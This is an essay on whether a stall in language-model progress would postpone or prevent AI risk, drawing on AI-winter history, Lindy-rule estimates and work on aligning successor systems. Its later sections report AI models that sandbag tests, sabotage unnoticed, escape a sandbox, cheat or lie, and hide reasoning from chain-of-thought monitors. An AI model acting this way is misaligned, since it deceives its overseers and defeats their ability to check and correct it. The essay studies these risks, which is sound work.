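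This is the best recent evidence for the sceptics, because an AI would have to do messy work to transform an economy or run a research programme. But it covers only four months, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. Staff also tend to give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the models improved.

A more direct test of the ability Patel thinks is missing would be to have an AI agent do a job for several months and then compare it with a new copy of the same agent. An experienced employee would far outperform a new one. If the experienced agent had no such advantage, it would still lack that ability, whatever it scored on benchmarks.

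## The argument that a stall only postpones the danger

Suppose someone ran that test and the experienced agent did no better than a fresh copy. People who think a stall only postpones the danger could accept the result and change little except when they expect the danger to arrive. They argue that human brains show general intelligence to be physically possible, and that whoever builds it in a machine will still gain enormously. They add that the reasons for expecting such a machine to have unsafe aims don't depend on its being a language model. If they are right, people will eventually find another way to build one even if current methods stall.

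### What would survive a stall

Steven Byrnes, who expects language models to fall short but still fears catastrophe, bases his argument on the human brain in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The genome that specifies the brain is small, and human brains had little time to evolve after the split from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning that nobody has found yet.

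The brain proves that some physical system can do all this, which supports the claim that engineers will eventually build one. It is much weaker evidence that the method is simple, or that they will find it within ten years. Byrnes himself notes that dozens of theories of the cortex disagree with one another, and that decades of work have produced only toy simulations.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini uses an analogy that separates the two claims. Builders can make a tower taller every year and still never reach the moon, because that takes a rocket. Carlini once thought deep learning might be such a tower, but he came to doubt the comparison because known physical laws limit a tower's height, and no comparable laws are known for deep learning. Even if the comparison holds, people did reach the moon by rocket, so a limit on deep learning would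 not rule out reaching advanced AI by another method.

The incentive to keep trying is less certain than the physics. In *But won't we run out of data*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI progress could stall and give humanity a respite. But they think private investment and revenue have ended the old cycle in which public funders paid for AI research, saw no results and withdrew. Private investors can withdraw too, as the discussion of a financial crash showed, although a product that people pay for gives them a reason to return.

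Aviation shows how a technology can stop improving for lack of demand. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes how propellers gave way to jets, each improving until it reached its limits. The airspeed record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster. General AI probably won't stall for this reason, because a machine that could do most human work would be valuable to almost every employer and government.

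In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes complains that critics keep treating a limit of language models as an answer to the whole case for AI catastrophe. The writer Venkatesh Rao argued that a language model trained on internet text will not become a powerful agent, though an AI trained with a robot body might. Byrnes replies that people would then build AI with robot bodies, and that Rao never asked whether this would be dangerous. Sarah Constantin explained why she was "not an AI doomer" while agreeing that AGI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making it value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She disputed only that AGI would come soon from scaling language models.

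Byrnes is right that this disagreement is about timing. A change of method could still make safe aims easier or harder to achieve, and he expects it to make them harder.

### Falling short without levelling off

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* saying that he stood by the essay but regretted the word "plateau". He had meant that language models might keep improving at some things but always be bad at others that transformative AI needs. Each new version of Stockfish, a leading chess program, crushes the one before, but nobody expects Stockfish to take over the world. A chess engine would "plateau" at 50% on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, but only because half the questions are not about chess.

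Another sceptical forecast, *A Bear Case*, makes a similar distinction. It predicts that no currently known line of progress will be enough for AGI, but it does not predict a plateau in pre-training, because pre-training should continue to improve models in other ways.

If they are right, people might not notice when the stall begins. Companies would keep releasing better models and earning money from them, and regulators would keep watching those models, while someone elsewhere worked on the missing method. Byrnes thinks campaigns against AI already overlook this kind of work. Researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can tell campaigners that they dislike language models too.

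Better scores by language models cannot refute Byrnes's view unless he names the ability they lack. He gives the example of founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. But he withholds most of his reasons for thinking that language models will never do this, because he thinks publishing them could help someone build the dangerous kind of AI. Outsiders therefore cannot check that part of his case, though the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

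### Estimates of the delay

Byrnes wrote in 2023 that 10 or 20 years would be more than enough for researchers to invent, refine and scale techniques that did not yet exist. He pointed out that AI had become a very different field over the previous 10 or 20 years. In 2025 he guessed, without much confidence, that AGI was 5 to 25 years away. When a reader objected that AI might stall for 30 years and that nothing guaranteed further progress, Byrnes agreed that there was no guarantee but said that requiring one was the wrong threshold, because people prepare for many risks that may never materialise.

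Other advocates also expect a delay, though for different reasons. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024) when the press was reporting that new models had disappointed their developers. The Center doubted the reports, but estimated that if they were true, superintelligence would arrive in the mid-2030s instead of 2027 or 2028, which it called "delay, not cancellation". The estimate assumes that developers continue along the same path more slowly, as they might if chips or electricity were scarce. It does not cover the case in which language models lack something that scaling cannot add.

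Yudkowsky and Soares, whose warning covers superintelligence of any design, address the possibility of a stall in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point to the field's record of overcoming obstacles and think other approaches may reach superintelligence soon if language models do not. People used to say that language models could not carry out long chains of reasoning because they produced answers in a single pass. Models now write out such chains and review them. This is a fair example of the field's ingenuity, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly developers could replace language models, because they overcame that limit by changing how they trained and used them.

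### Alexander's calculation

Alexander tries to estimate the wait for a replacement in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He assumes for the sake of argument that language models cannot become AGI and asks how large the missing advance would be. Then he applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last, on average, about as long again as it has lasted already. If the last comparable advance came a years ago, a common mathematical form of the rule is:

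**P(wait longer than t) = a / (a + t)**

The formula assumes that today is a random point in the interval between two advances. Let u be the fraction of the interval that has already passed. The whole interval lasts a/u years, so the remaining wait is a/u − a. This is longer than t only if u is less than a/(a + t). Since u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the probability that the wait is longer than t is a/(a + t).

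Alexander illustrates the idea with geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, a visitor who knows nothing else about it should expect another eruption soon. The formula gives an 86% chance of one within the hour. For a geyser that has been quiet for 100,000 years, the chance is about one in a billion.

The median wait for the next advance equals the time since the last one of its size, and there is a 25% chance that the wait will be less than a third of that time. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote, so the median wait for an equally large advance is nine years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so for an advance of that size the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs an advance as large as one of these should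 give it a 25% chance in the next three to five years, which is about when many people who believe in language models expect AGI.

The formula also gives a 10% chance that no advance as large as the transformer will appear for 81 years, and a 10% chance that none as large as deep learning will appear for 144 years. Anyone who accepts the 25% chance of a short delay should also accept these figures.

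### Testing the estimate

The result depends heavily on which past advance one chooses. Alexander's landmarks also include the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, which he dates to 1967, and the step-by-step reasoning that developers added to language models in 2024. The table applies his rule to four of the landmarks, counting from 2026.

| Size of advance needed | Years since the last one | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Chance by 2100 |
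|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 60% | 83% | 97% |
| Transformer | 9 | 25% | 53% | 89% |
| Deep learning | 16 | 16% | 38% | 82% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 59 | 5% | 14% | 56% |

Every row of the table uses the same formula, but the chance within ten years ranges from 14% to 83%. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over how AGI will affect society are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, rather than objective ones about the technology. The table partly supports them, because its rows differ only in which past event counts as the precedent. Alexander's choice is still reasonable, because sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say that the field went wrong with language models and transformers, and LeCun expects a successor within deep learning.

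Past data provide only a weak check on the rule. In 1983, 16 years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given a median date of 1999 for the next advance of that size. If deep learning was that advance, it came in 2010. The rule would have given a 37% chance of waiting until 2010 or later, so the miss is not surprising, but one interval cannot show that the rule works.

Alexander also assumes that one advance would be enough for AGI. If AGI needed two advances as large as the transformer, and researchers could look for both at once, the chance of finding both within three years would be 25% × 25%, or about 6%. The median wait would be 22 years instead of nine. If researchers could start looking for the second only after finding the first, the chance would fall to about 4% and the median would rise to 28 years, assuming each search had the same distribution of waiting times.

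A large advance might also transform robotics or image generation, for example, without providing the missing ability. If only half of all transformer-sized advances would lead to AGI, the 25% chance would fall to about 12%.

A new method would also take time to develop, but Alexander argues that it could take less than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. Developers spent most of that period scaling up, he says, and would not need to do so again. A laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough computing power to train a network the size of a human brain. Byrnes guesses that, with the right algorithm, a single gaming graphics chip could train a human-level AI from scratch.

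One critic, in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, replies that the first version of any new method will be inefficient. It might need 1,000 times the computation that a human brain performs in a lifetime, and reducing that requirement would take years of research. Progress could then be limited by how fast computing power grows, although the critic concedes that data centres built for language models would help.

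A rough calculation suggests they would help a lot. Byrnes estimates that a brain performs fewer calculations per second than one good data-centre chip, which can do about 10¹⁵. At that rate, 30 years of experience comes to about 10²⁴ operations. The critic's inefficient version, with 1,000 times as much experience, would need 10²⁷. That is only twice the training compute of Grok 4, so a leading laboratory could already run it. But estimates of the brain's computation vary by several orders of magnitude. If the true figure were 100 times higher, the run would need 10²⁹ operations, about half of what Epoch AI projected for the largest run of 2030, and a stall in computing power could delay it for years.

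Raw computing power may also be the wrong measure. Current data centres are good at processing huge batches of data in parallel, but a method that learned mostly from its own experience, one step at a time, might use them poorly.

These doubts affect estimates of near-term risk. The earlier table of yearly probabilities assumed that, after a plateau in 2028, approaches other than language models would together have a 2–3% chance each year of producing transformative AI, or about 19% over nine years. Alexander's rule gives a 50% chance over nine years of an advance as large as the transformer. If that were also the chance of transformative AI, a plateau would provide much less protection than the table suggests. But if only half of such advances were of the right kind, and developers needed five years to turn one into a working system, the chance would fall to about 15%. The rule is a good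 reason not to ignore the next decade just because transformative AI would need a new paradigm, but it doesn't show that the decade would be almost as dangerous as if language models had succeeded.

### Whether a stall redirects research or starves it

Alexander's rule treats the wait as independent of the stall, but he expects a stall to speed up the search for new methods. Laboratories have little reason to risk money on unproven methods while larger language models still bring better results. If that stopped, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives already available, then resume scaling with whatever worked.

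In the comments on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes says he thinks a pause in scaling would probably speed up the search for better algorithms, because very large training runs may be a distraction from it. More researchers and companies could also afford to reach the frontier if it stopped moving, and they would have to compete on the quality of their algorithms. He therefore considers a pause probably good if dangerous AI would come from language models, and probably counterproductive if it would come from something very different.

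Byrnes also lists reasons a pause could slow research on algorithms. Researchers would have weaker AI assistants, the companies would have less profit to reinvest, and some discoveries may require training runs at least as large as GPT-4's. A reader who disagreed with his overall judgment thought that plenty of people were already working on algorithms, so a pause would add few more, while better AI assistants would speed up everyone's work. Byrnes, who compares such assistants to ordinary programming tools, said he was not very confident.

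The strength of this argument depends largely on what causes the stall. If human-made data ran out or the returns to training fell, laboratories would keep their staff, chips and revenue, and would have strong reasons to try new methods. A legal cap on large training runs would also push researchers towards new methods, in this case ones that work at a smaller scale. Alexander's account fits these cases well, though a few months seems optimistic for a search that might have to produce an advance as important as the transformer.

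A financial crash would be different. Suppose a laboratory spends 5% of its research budget on alternatives to language models, and a crash cuts the whole budget by 80%. The laboratory would then have to spend 25% of the remaining budget on alternatives to keep that work at its previous level. Managers short of cash might well reduce the share spent on alternatives instead, to protect the product that brings in revenue. Alexander considers his rule an upper bound on the wait because the number of AI researchers has been growing at an unprecedented rate. A crash could reverse that growth, and past AI winters show that the effects can last for years.

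Even a crash might not stop the kind of research that worries Byrnes most. He thinks progress towards the next paradigm depends mainly on researchers who experiment with toy models and share the results online, and this work takes little money. If the critic of his essay is right that new methods first become useful at massive scale, a shortage of money and chips would hold them back much more. Who is right also affects how much warning people would get. Byrnes expects a new method to look unimpressive until it is perhaps 30 person-years of work or less from superintelligence. The critic expects weaker versions to appear earlier, perhaps in combination with language models, and to improve over a longer period.

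### What would make the argument fail

The argument would fail if something permanently prevented engineers from building the kind of intelligence that evolution produced, but no known physical law does. The brain's method of learning might prove too hard for people to work out, or a machine that used it might cost more than its work was worth. Either obstacle could last a long time, though cheaper hardware and better tools for studying the brain would gradually weaken both.

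A ban could also prevent the danger instead of postponing it, as long as states enforced it indefinitely. The less computing power the new method needed, the harder this would be. States could monitor a few companies with enormous data centres. But if Byrnes is right about gaming chips, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known, and inspectors could not watch them all.

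The argument would also fail if the delay gave researchers enough time to learn how to make advanced AI safe. Nobody knows how long that would take, or how much of the work could begin before the new method exists. If it took 20 years, Alexander's rule would give a 31% chance that no advance as large as the transformer came first, and a 44% chance that none as large as deep learning did. If it took 50 years, the chances would be 15% and 24%. So if his rule is right and the safety problem can be solved within a few decades, there is a substantial chance that a stall would last long enough to prevent the danger rather than only postpone it.

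## What past AI winters show about recovery

Alexander's rule estimates the wait for a new method from the dates of past advances. Another way to judge how long a delay might last is to look at AI's past stalls, known as AI winters, when funding for AI and confidence in it collapsed for years. Most accounts list two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Neural networks had a separate, longer winter.

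### Machine translation after 1966

An early collapse was limited to machine translation. The US government began funding research on it in the 1950s, mainly so that its scientists and officials could read Russian. In 1964 the funding agencies had the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, to assess the results. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that about $20 million had been spent over ten years, and that there was no useful machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. The Air Force had a working system, but people had to correct its output, which brought the cost to $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Contract translators charged $33, and there were more translators than jobs.

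Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, finds that the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for machine translation research for about twenty years. He thinks the research had received $12–13 million, less than the reported total, which included computer equipment and unrelated work. A project at Wayne State University lasted until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975, and research continued to progress in Europe and Japan. *Machine Translation Resurrected*, in The Scientist, reports that the National Science Foundation gave the subject no further attention until it co-sponsored a conference in 1985. Hutchins dates the change in government attitude to a review published in 1992.

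The committee wanted some research on computers and language to continue, and its chairman recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, more than the government's average yearly spending on machine translation. But other scientists came away thinking that machine translation was hopeless, and Hutchins recalls that an interest in it became almost shameful. A loss of confidence can therefore do more damage than the findings that caused it justify.

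### Lighthill, DARPA and the disputed first winter

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI as an outsider. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) approved of automation for specific purposes and of computer models of the brain, though it found the results of both disappointing. It was much harsher about the work meant to connect them, which mostly involved building robots with general abilities.

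Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets larger. If a program can choose among ten actions at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only three steps further. Lighthill was therefore largely right that more computing power would not have rescued the general search methods of the time.

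An overview published with the report describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next major British effort followed a September 1982 review, which led to new government money under the Alvey programme. The historian Jon Agar shows in *What is science for?* (2020) that the Council gave early direction to the supposedly independent report. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the Council wanted grounds to withdraw money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. So this winter had a political cause as well as a technical one.

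American AI depended even more on a single sponsor. The defence research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford. According to Technology's Stories, the agency began to cut this funding in the early 1970s, when the machines that AI's pioneers had promised did not appear. Haigh writes that in 1973 Congress also prohibited the agency from funding research not directly related to military needs.

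Haigh denies that this amounted to a winter. The main American society for AI enthusiasts grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23% a year. Membership figures don't show how much money the leading laboratories lost, but they are good evidence that people did not abandon the field when its largest sponsor reduced its funding.

Large-scale government funding returned in the early 1980s, mainly because of international rivalry. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build computers for AI. The Stanford researcher Edward Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the government invested heavily. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, and DARPA with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

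### The collapse of expert systems

Much of the new money went to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected by interviewing human specialists. Haigh describes their rise and fall in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. The best-known example, XCON, began with 480 rules for configuring computers made by DEC. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold expert-system software, and several manufacturers sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run the programming language that most AI researchers used. Perhaps 7,000 of these machines existed by 1988.

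At a conference in 1984, the computer scientist Drew McDermott described what he called an unlikely worst case, in which, within five years, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme collapses, Japan gives up, the start-ups fail, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." Much of this happened. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned its plan for a self-driving military vehicle. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of the programme that Haigh quotes, Roland and Shiman write that the agency's leaders swept it "under the carpet". Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s without displacing conventional computers. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a July 1990 Wall Street Journal headline reporting "big cutbacks" in the American AI industry.

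IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the commercial failure to specialised hardware that could not compete with cheap desktop computers. That explains the collapse of the Lisp machine market, but sellers of software could have moved to the cheaper computers. Haigh's explanation accounts better for their failure. Companies bought expert systems to automate expertise and then had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to do this, which few other companies could afford.

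Strategic Computing was also an early bet on scaling. Its planners assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert reasoning would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Computers improved, but these methods did not produce the promised systems. Speech recognition did progress well, and some vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University helped later work on self-driving cars.

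Public money for computing continued after the programme ended, and DARPA moved its effort to high-performance computers for numerical work. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that federal funding for computer science research grew from under $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995, a period that includes both winters. The rule-based approach also survived, though it did not lead the next boom. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge as rules, moved to a private company in 1994 and now has about 30 million rules.

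### Neural networks out of favour

The next boom came from a method that most AI researchers had dismissed twice. A perceptron, an early and very simple neural network, multiplies each input by a weight and gives an output of 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed what such networks could not do. The standard example is "one or the other, but not both". With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and weights w₁ and w₂, the network would have to meet four conditions:

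- The output is 1 when only the first input is 1, so w₁ > t.
- The output is 1 when only the second input is 1, so w₂ > t.
- The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, so t ≥ 0.
- The output is 0 when both inputs are 1, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

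A network with a second layer can compute this function, but researchers had no widely known way to train one. Most of the field turned to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. Haigh notes that the leading textbook of the late 1970s never mentioned neural networks, and that its main rival in 1983 dismissed them in two sentences.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a training method called backpropagation. It works backwards through the network's layers from the error in the output, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect that error. The program then adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. This removed the obstacle, but the second winter began soon afterwards. By the 1990s, IEEE Spectrum reports, neither symbolic AI nor neural networks were fashionable among academics, because both seemed to have failed.

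Work on neural networks continued under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition, as McDermott had foreseen. The work needed little money. In the 1990s, Yann LeCun and his colleagues built networks that read handwritten bank cheques, and from 2004 a small Canadian programme supported Hinton and others.

The breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in ImageNet, a competition to identify objects in photographs. The network's error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best entry. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled images, using two graphics chips made for video games. It included some newer techniques, but its basic design and training method came from the 1980s. The main change since then was the supply of data and cheap computing power. The photographs came from the web and the chips from the games industry,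 so progress made for other reasons had ended the winter.

Neural networks took 26 years after backpropagation to succeed, largely because computers were too slow and data too scarce. A successor to language models that could run on today's chips might take much less time.

### How long recovery took

The length of an AI winter depends heavily on which events mark its start and end. One version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* article dates the second winter from 1987 to 2000, while the version Haigh quotes ends it in 1993. Haigh describes a two-decade slump. He points out that references to AI in English-language books were still falling in 2010, when they were less than a third as common as at their peak.

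| Case | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation | ALPAC's report, 1966 | Conference, 1985 | 19 |
| US machine translation | ALPAC's report, 1966 | Government review, 1992 | 26 |
| AI in Britain | Lighthill's report, 1973 | Review of new research, 1982 | 9 |
| First winter, by Wikipedia's dates | 1974 | 1980 | 6 |
| First winter, by society membership | No decline | – | 0 |
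| Second winter, shortest dating | 1987 | 1993 | 6 |
| Second winter, to the neural-network revival | 1987 | 2012 | 25 |
| Neural networks, to a workable training method | *Perceptrons*, 1969 | 1986 | 17 |
| Neural networks, to the revival | *Perceptrons*, 1969 | 2012 | 43 |

If a winter began in 2028 and lasted six years, it would end in 2034 and cover most of the next decade. A 25-year winter would end in 2053, and even a repeat of the 43-year wait would end in 2071, with 29 years of the century left. The precedents therefore fit the view that a stall can greatly lower near-term risk while mostly postponing the danger.

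The longer figures overstate how much progress stopped. Researchers did much of the work behind the 2012 result during the winter, so a forecaster should not treat those 25 years as lost time. For the risk argument, the most relevant end date for a winter is when AI systems begin to gain dangerous abilities again, which may be well before or after investors return.

AI has had too few collapses to estimate the probability of recovery. Suppose one counts three, all followed by recovery. If the true chance of recovery were only 37% each time, three in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so the record is only weak evidence against even that low figure. The cases also overlap, since the second winter affected both neural networks and expert systems. Selection may bias the record too, because historians would have had less reason to study AI's winters if AI had never revived.

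### Whether the precedent still applies

Today's AI companies have many paying customers, whereas early AI relied on a few government sponsors because it had little to sell. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time. Databases became standard in businesses, and companies such as Oracle thrived. People can use language models, like databases, without hiring a team to write rules. Income from customers would probably keep some AI development going through a crash.

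*When it all comes crashing down*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in late 2025, cites MIT research in which 95% of companies got no return from their generative AI trials. Trials are a poor guide to mature use, but customers who see no benefit could eventually stop buying, as buyers of expert systems did.

Much more capital is also at stake now. The ten-year cost of Strategic Computing equals about half a day of investment by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at their 2026 rate of spending, or a day or two after adjusting for inflation. In the 1990s researchers could do leading work on neural networks with an ordinary academic budget. After a crash today, a university could still test new ideas on small models, but it could not afford to train models at the current frontier.

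The stock of chips would help most in a short winter. Lisp machines were of little use once people stopped buying Lisp software, whereas today's AI chips can run many kinds of neural network. But Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy specialist quoted in the Bulletin, says AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years and wear out quickly under heavy use. Fibre-optic cable from the dot-com boom, by contrast, remained useful for decades. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 26% would be left after six years and 1% after twenty. Chips lose value partly because newer ones compete with them, so they would hold their value longer if the crash also slowed the development of new chips.

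The most important difference from the past is that a new AI winter could slow progress in chips. During the second winter, buyers of personal computers and video games paid for better chips whether or not AI succeeded. Now much of the investment in advanced chips depends on demand from AI. At the recent pace of 28% a year, chips would become about 12 times as efficient over a ten-year winter. At half that pace, the gain would be less than fourfold. Phones, games and scientific computing would still support some progress, but researchers could not count on benefiting as much from other industries' chips as they did in 2012.

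A crash might not affect every country equally. AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while the field declined in the United States and Britain. Lizzi Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy quoted by the Bulletin, thinks China is less exposed to a collapse of the current boom because it concentrates on using AI in manufacturing, logistics and public services. This might keep Chinese developers in business, though they would not necessarily fund the most advanced models. A crash could set American laboratories back by years while research continued in China, much as machine translation research continued in Europe and Japan after 1966.

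## Whether a successor to language models would be harder to align

A method that most researchers had dismissed ended the last AI winter, and an unfamiliar method might end the next stall. Developers would then have to align a new kind of AI, that is, give it aims that match what people want from it. If this proved harder than aligning language models, the stall would delay the first step of the risk argument but strengthen the second.

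The behaviour of language models has reassured some people who study alignment. The forum essay *How hard a problem is alignment* reports that its author's estimate of the chance of doom fell over about five years, mainly because of properties of language models and progress in aligning them. Anyone who reasons this way should worry more if they learn that advanced AI will come from something other than language models.

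### What language models have in their favour

Language models begin by learning to imitate people, which gives them habits such as helpfulness and honesty as well as knowledge. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more common. Developers do not have to define kindness, because they only have to select behaviour that the model already produces.

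Byrnes accepts in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that this is a real advantage. He illustrates it with invented probabilities that a model will produce a correct proof of a hard theorem: 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained network, 0.1% after pre-training, 1% after human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. Pre-training accounts for 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale (47 of 49.5 factors of ten). But the later stages raise the success rate another 300-fold, and they reward success however the model achieves it.

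Byrnes thinks this later training is weakening the advantage. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that after pre-training 60% of a model's tendencies are friendly and would stay so, 3% are friendly only until betrayal becomes beneficial, and 37% are rude or incoherent. Human raters can remove the last group but cannot tell the first two apart, so the ratio between those two stays at 20 to 1. If training for success then favours the treacherous tendencies tenfold, the ratio falls to 2 to 1. In practice, users have reported that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones. Byrnes concedes that some of the cheating came from faulty training tasks, which developers can fix.

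Language models have also improved gradually and in public, so researchers and millions of users could find the faults of one generation before the next arrived. The rapid jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores and the sandbox escape by an unreleased OpenAI model suggest that progress is now less gradual and less public than it was.

### Reading a model's reasoning

The most practical advantage may be that language models do much of their reasoning in words. A second AI system can read a reasoning model's written steps, known as its chain of thought, and flag signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this can work: models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to, and on hard enough tasks they have to.

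A transformer has to write out long reasoning because information passes only upwards through its layers. The only way to send a result from the top layer back to the bottom is to write a word and read it again. A network with 100 layers can therefore take at most 100 steps in sequence before it writes something, so a plan that needed 10,000 such steps would have to pass through the written text about 100 times.

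In tests, models that cheated have often written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues warn that the text may leave out the incriminating part, and that some harmful acts need little reasoning. They also describe several ways to lose what readability there is:

- Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in plain English.
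- Training the reasoning itself to look good may teach a model to hide its motives.
- New architectures may let a model reason at length without writing anything.

Researchers have begun to track the problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring a chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

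By September 2026 the loss of monitorability was measurable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The model's system card, a longer technical document, calls the drop in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning looks like, scoring 60.9% to Sol's 16.1%, according to Forkast. This is bad for monitoring because a model that can shape its reasoning can also disguise it.

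According to system card passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI tested Astra in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where testers pushed it to evade the monitors. When pushed, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the habit of writing down reasoning has weakened, but the need to do so on hard tasks may remain.

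OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. This counts against the idea that stronger models must behave worse. But if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, the number could also have halved because the monitor caught half as much misaligned behaviour, even if the behaviour itself hadn't changed.

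Astra can take more steps before writing because OpenAI used a technique called recurrent depth, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*. The network runs a block of layers several times, feeding the output straight back in without turning it into words. If 40 of the 100 layers in the earlier example formed a block that ran five times, the model could take 260 steps before writing, and the 10,000-step plan would pass through text fewer than 40 times.

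Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons that do not depend on architecture. Nobody has shown how much of Astra's decline came from recurrent depth. Kokotajlo worries that other companies will go further. They have reason to, because looped designs matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power in studies Kahn reports, and because hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy.

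Language models could therefore become less readable without any change of paradigm, and systems built on a new paradigm might never be readable. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses how developers could use monitoring to argue that a system is safe, provided the most advanced AIs "keep looking like LLMs".

### Byrnes's case for a more dangerous successor

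Byrnes expects the successor to be a reinforcement learner that copies the human brain's learning method and plans with its own model of the world. The model predicts the outcome of a plan, a second learned part called the critic estimates how good that outcome would be, and the system carries out the plan with the best estimate. Programmers write a reward function, which is code that scores what actually happens, and the critic learns from those scores. The most similar existing system is MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learned board games and video games by planning with a model it had built itself.

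Byrnes expects such a system to need little computing power. He also expects it to arrive suddenly, because of how it would learn. Language models acquire human knowledge quickly by imitation, which makes them useful early but leaves it unclear how they would go far beyond that knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, but once it could reach human level, the same ability would let it go further. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, needed a lot of work to match skilled players and little more to surpass them all. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run. Developers would then have few weaker versions to learn from.

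Byrnes's central point is that a machine can learn what people do without acquiring their motives. Pre-training makes a language model do what it observes people doing. In Byrnes's contrasting example, a person who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives her a reason to queue only if she already wants some. Most people also feel a pull to fit in and to care about others, which Byrnes attributes to drives built into the human brain. A machine without those drives would treat everything it learned about people as information it could use to help or manipulate them.

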